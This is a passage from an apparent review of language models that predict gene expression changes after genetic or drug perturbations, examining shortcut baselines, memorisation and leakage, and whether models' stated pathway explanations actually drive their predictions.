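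These rewards depend only on the final answer, so a "yes" supported by an invented pathway earns the same 0.8 as one supported by a correct pathway. *DC-W2S* (2026) warns that training on outcomes alone allows models to reach correct answers through flawed intermediate steps. Istrate and colleagues add small rewards for the format and for mentioning the genes, and in some versions a reward based on facts from the Gene Ontology. The Gene Ontology reward encourages the model to know true facts about a gene, but not necessarily to use them. It also made the model better at recognising real effects but worse at recognising when there was no effect.

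The biological models that provide this feedback are simpler than the paper's term "world models" suggests. In the main tests, they are small neural networks with 64 hidden units, trained on PerturbQA data from other cell lines. One of them receives each gene only as an arbitrary number, so it can learn from the data how often a gene changes but has no information about what the gene does. A language model trained on this network's predictions performed about as well as one trained on experimental results.

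| Method | F1 | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| rbio1, trained on experimental results | 0.786 | 0.907 |
| rbio1, trained on a model's predictions | 0.714 | 0.889 |
| SUMMER | 0.695 | 0.799 |
| GEARS | 0.296 | 0.588 |
| rbio1's language model before training | 0.231 | 0.522 |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on changed and unchanged pairs. Both versions of rbio1 in the table received an extra instruction to evaluate each step logically, which raised F1 by about 0.04. The instruction therefore affects the answers, but that doesn't show that the model reaches them through the steps it writes down.

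Biohub's *Reasoning with cells* acknowledges that training on such "soft" outcomes could produce an inaccurate model, and describes comparisons with several language models as the safeguard. Those comparisons can't show whether rbio1 has mainly learned which genes change easily. Unlike the original PerturbQA scores, the figures in the table pool all genes, so a method can do well without using any information about the knockdown.

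### How much the knockdown matters

In *Plausibility Is Not Prediction*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well this shortcut works. Their baseline scores a gene by the share of training perturbations that changed it. If a gene changed in 30 of 100 training knockdowns, it scores 0.3 for every new knockdown.

In K562, this baseline had a pooled AUROC of 0.954 and an F1 of 0.734. The F1 is close to rbio1's scores, but those cover all four cell lines, so the comparison is approximate. The baseline's per-gene AUROC was necessarily 0.500. Two recent models without a language component also had high pooled AUROCs but per-gene AUROCs near chance. On data from drug-treated melanoma cells, STATE scored 0.992 pooled and 0.492 per gene, and PerturbDiff scored 0.987 and 0.511.

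Language models that reasoned about each pair separately did badly on both measures. With a SUMMER-style prompt, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.511 pooled and 0.485 per gene in K562. Its F1 was 0.168, far below the 0.695 that Istrate and colleagues report for SUMMER, so the method's results seem to depend heavily on the language model or on implementation details.

Some models also answered "yes" far too often. *VCWorld* presents a "white-box" cell simulator that combines structured biological knowledge with a language model's stepwise reasoning. Yuan and colleagues tested several language models on the melanoma data with VCWorld-style prompts. Of the drug–gene pairs in these data, 29 per cent showed a change. Mistral 7B answered "yes" to 92 per cent of the questions it answered, compared with 27 per cent for Qwen3.5-9B. One can find some connection between almost any drug and any gene, and a weak model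 may treat it as evidence of an effect.

Yuan and colleagues propose CORE, which shows the language model how related perturbations affected the same gene. Each perturbation gets a weight according to its similarity to the one in question, and the score is

V⁺/(V⁺ + V⁻)

where V⁺ is the total weight of the perturbations that changed the gene and V⁻ that of the perturbations that did not. If two related knockdowns with weights of 0.9 and 0.6 changed the gene and one with a weight of 0.5 did not, the score is 1.5/2 = 0.75, whatever the gene's general tendency. The full method also borrows evidence from genes with similar responses.

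Without a language model, this vote had a per-gene AUROC of 0.711 in K562, well above the scores in the original PerturbQA study. When Qwen3.5-9B was given the vote and the evidence behind it, and could adjust the result, the AUROC fell to 0.607, so the useful information was in the measured outcomes rather than the model's interpretation of them.

The gain from CORE's prompt is also smaller than it appears, because Yuan and colleagues multiply each language model's score by the share of questions it answered. On the melanoma data, GPT-5.4 mini's per-gene AUROC rose from 0.492 with the VCWorld-style prompt to 0.556 with CORE's, while the share of questions it answered rose from 89.3 to 99.0 per cent. Dividing each score by that share gives about 0.55 and 0.56, so most of the improvement came from answering more questions.

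CORE also supplies paths from the knowledge graph, which can look like explanations even when they aren't. One path links canagliflozin, a diabetes drug, to the gene NUP58 through another drug, clofarabine, which raises NUP58 and has a recorded interaction with canagliflozin. That path gives no reason to expect canagliflozin to raise NUP58. The prompt includes a warning that a short path is not sufficient evidence of an effect.

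### Whether the models had seen the results

A language model could also score well by recalling the experimental results from its training text. The K562 and RPE1 data appeared in 2022, and the HepG2 and Jurkat data in July 2024. Wu and colleagues argue that PerturbQA requires prediction rather than recall, because they downloaded the knowledge graphs before the July 2024 release and only about 3 per cent of the test pairs are known to interact physically. This makes it unlikely that the knowledge graphs contain the answers, but it doesn't rule out that Llama 3 saw the results in training.

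The results without retrieved outcomes are better evidence. Llama 3 scored 0.51 and 0.48 on the two older cell lines and 0.49 on both newer ones. A model that had memorised the published results should have scored above chance, at least on the older data. This doesn't rule out memorisation in later models, because PerturbQA's labels have been public since 2025. Qwen3.5-9B's score of 0.485 shows no sign of memorised answers, but a model with a high score would need its own check. *BioDiscoveryAgent* (2024) included an unpublished dataset when testing its agent for choosing genes to perturb, because the agent's model might have memorised published results.

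Leakage between cell lines is a more specific concern for rbio1. PerturbQA splits knockdowns into training and test sets separately for each cell line, so a knockdown reserved for testing in HepG2 may be in the training data for K562. A model trained on all four lines could have seen the effects of the same knockdown in other cells. Transferring those effects is useful, but easier than predicting the effects of a knockdown that no one has measured.

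### Taking the explanation away

The most direct evidence on stated reasoning comes from *PertReason* (Kim, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which combines genetic and drug experiments with pathways from a knowledge graph. Models had to predict whether a gene's expression would rise, fall or stay unchanged, and list the links that lead from the perturbation to the gene.

To create reference explanations, Kim and colleagues searched the graph for paths. For genes that changed, they kept only paths whose signs multiply to give the direction of the measured change. In the earlier example, knocking down X counts as −1, activating W as +1 and inhibiting Z as −1. The product is +1, so the path is kept if Z rose. A path with random signs would pass this filter half the time. A biologist compared 160 reference explanations with the literature and judged 58 per cent supported, 39 per cent uncertain and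 3 per cent unsupported. Matching a reference is therefore only moderate evidence that an explanation is true.

Kim and colleagues trained PertReasonLM, a version of Qwen3-4B, on both outcomes and reference explanations. They tested models with and without candidate paths in the prompt. The paths fit the cell's normal gene expression but may not agree with the measured result. An explanation counts as correct if the links it lists form a connected chain and include at least half of the reference links.

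| Model | Paths in the prompt | Balanced accuracy | Reference links recovered | Right answer, wrong reason | Wrong answer, right reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | No | 0.343 | 13.5% | 26.9% | 3.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Yes | 0.364 | 84.0% | 2.6% | 52.6% |
| PertReasonLM | No | 0.677 | 34.2% | 46.0% | 9.9% |
| PertReasonLM | Yes | 0.681 | 97.9% | 1.8% | 29.1% |

Removing the paths hardly changed PertReasonLM's accuracy, but the model then recovered only about a third as many reference links. The supplied paths thus determined most of the model's stated reasons but had little effect on its accuracy. This was even clearer in untrained Qwen3-4B, which reproduced 84 per cent of the reference links when given paths, although its accuracy was close to the 0.333 expected from guessing. Further training by reinforcement learning raised PertReasonLM's accuracy to 0.704 with paths and 0.695 without.

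The paths may still have influenced individual answers, because accuracy could stay equal if some answers improved while others got worse. When Kim and colleagues supplied the reference paths, which they had selected using the correct answers, accuracy rose to 0.792. PertReasonLM therefore makes some use of a path, but it still gives many wrong answers when the path agrees with the right one.

Falsifying the evidence is a more informative test than removing it. If the prompt described W as activating Z instead of inhibiting it, a model that relies on this link should reverse its prediction. If the model kept its prediction and rewrote the explanation to fit, it would have reached the prediction some other way and added the explanation as a justification. In SUMMER's prompt, one could similarly swap the outcomes of the retrieved knockdowns and leave the gene descriptions unchanged.

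PertReasonLM's accuracy without paths must come from what it learned in training. Kim and colleagues suggest that it recalls regularities in how genes respond to perturbations. Some of these regularities may only reflect that certain genes tend to change, a possibility the main comparison can't rule out because it includes no baseline for it. General-purpose models had less of this knowledge to draw on. On a smaller set of the same questions, GPT-5.4 scored 0.386 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.437.

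Kim and colleagues also compared their automatic measures with judgments of how well the biological literature supports each explanation. Explanations that recovered more reference links tended to have better support. Similarity in Gene Ontology terms was weakly associated with worse support, so an explanation can include the right kind of process but the wrong mechanism.
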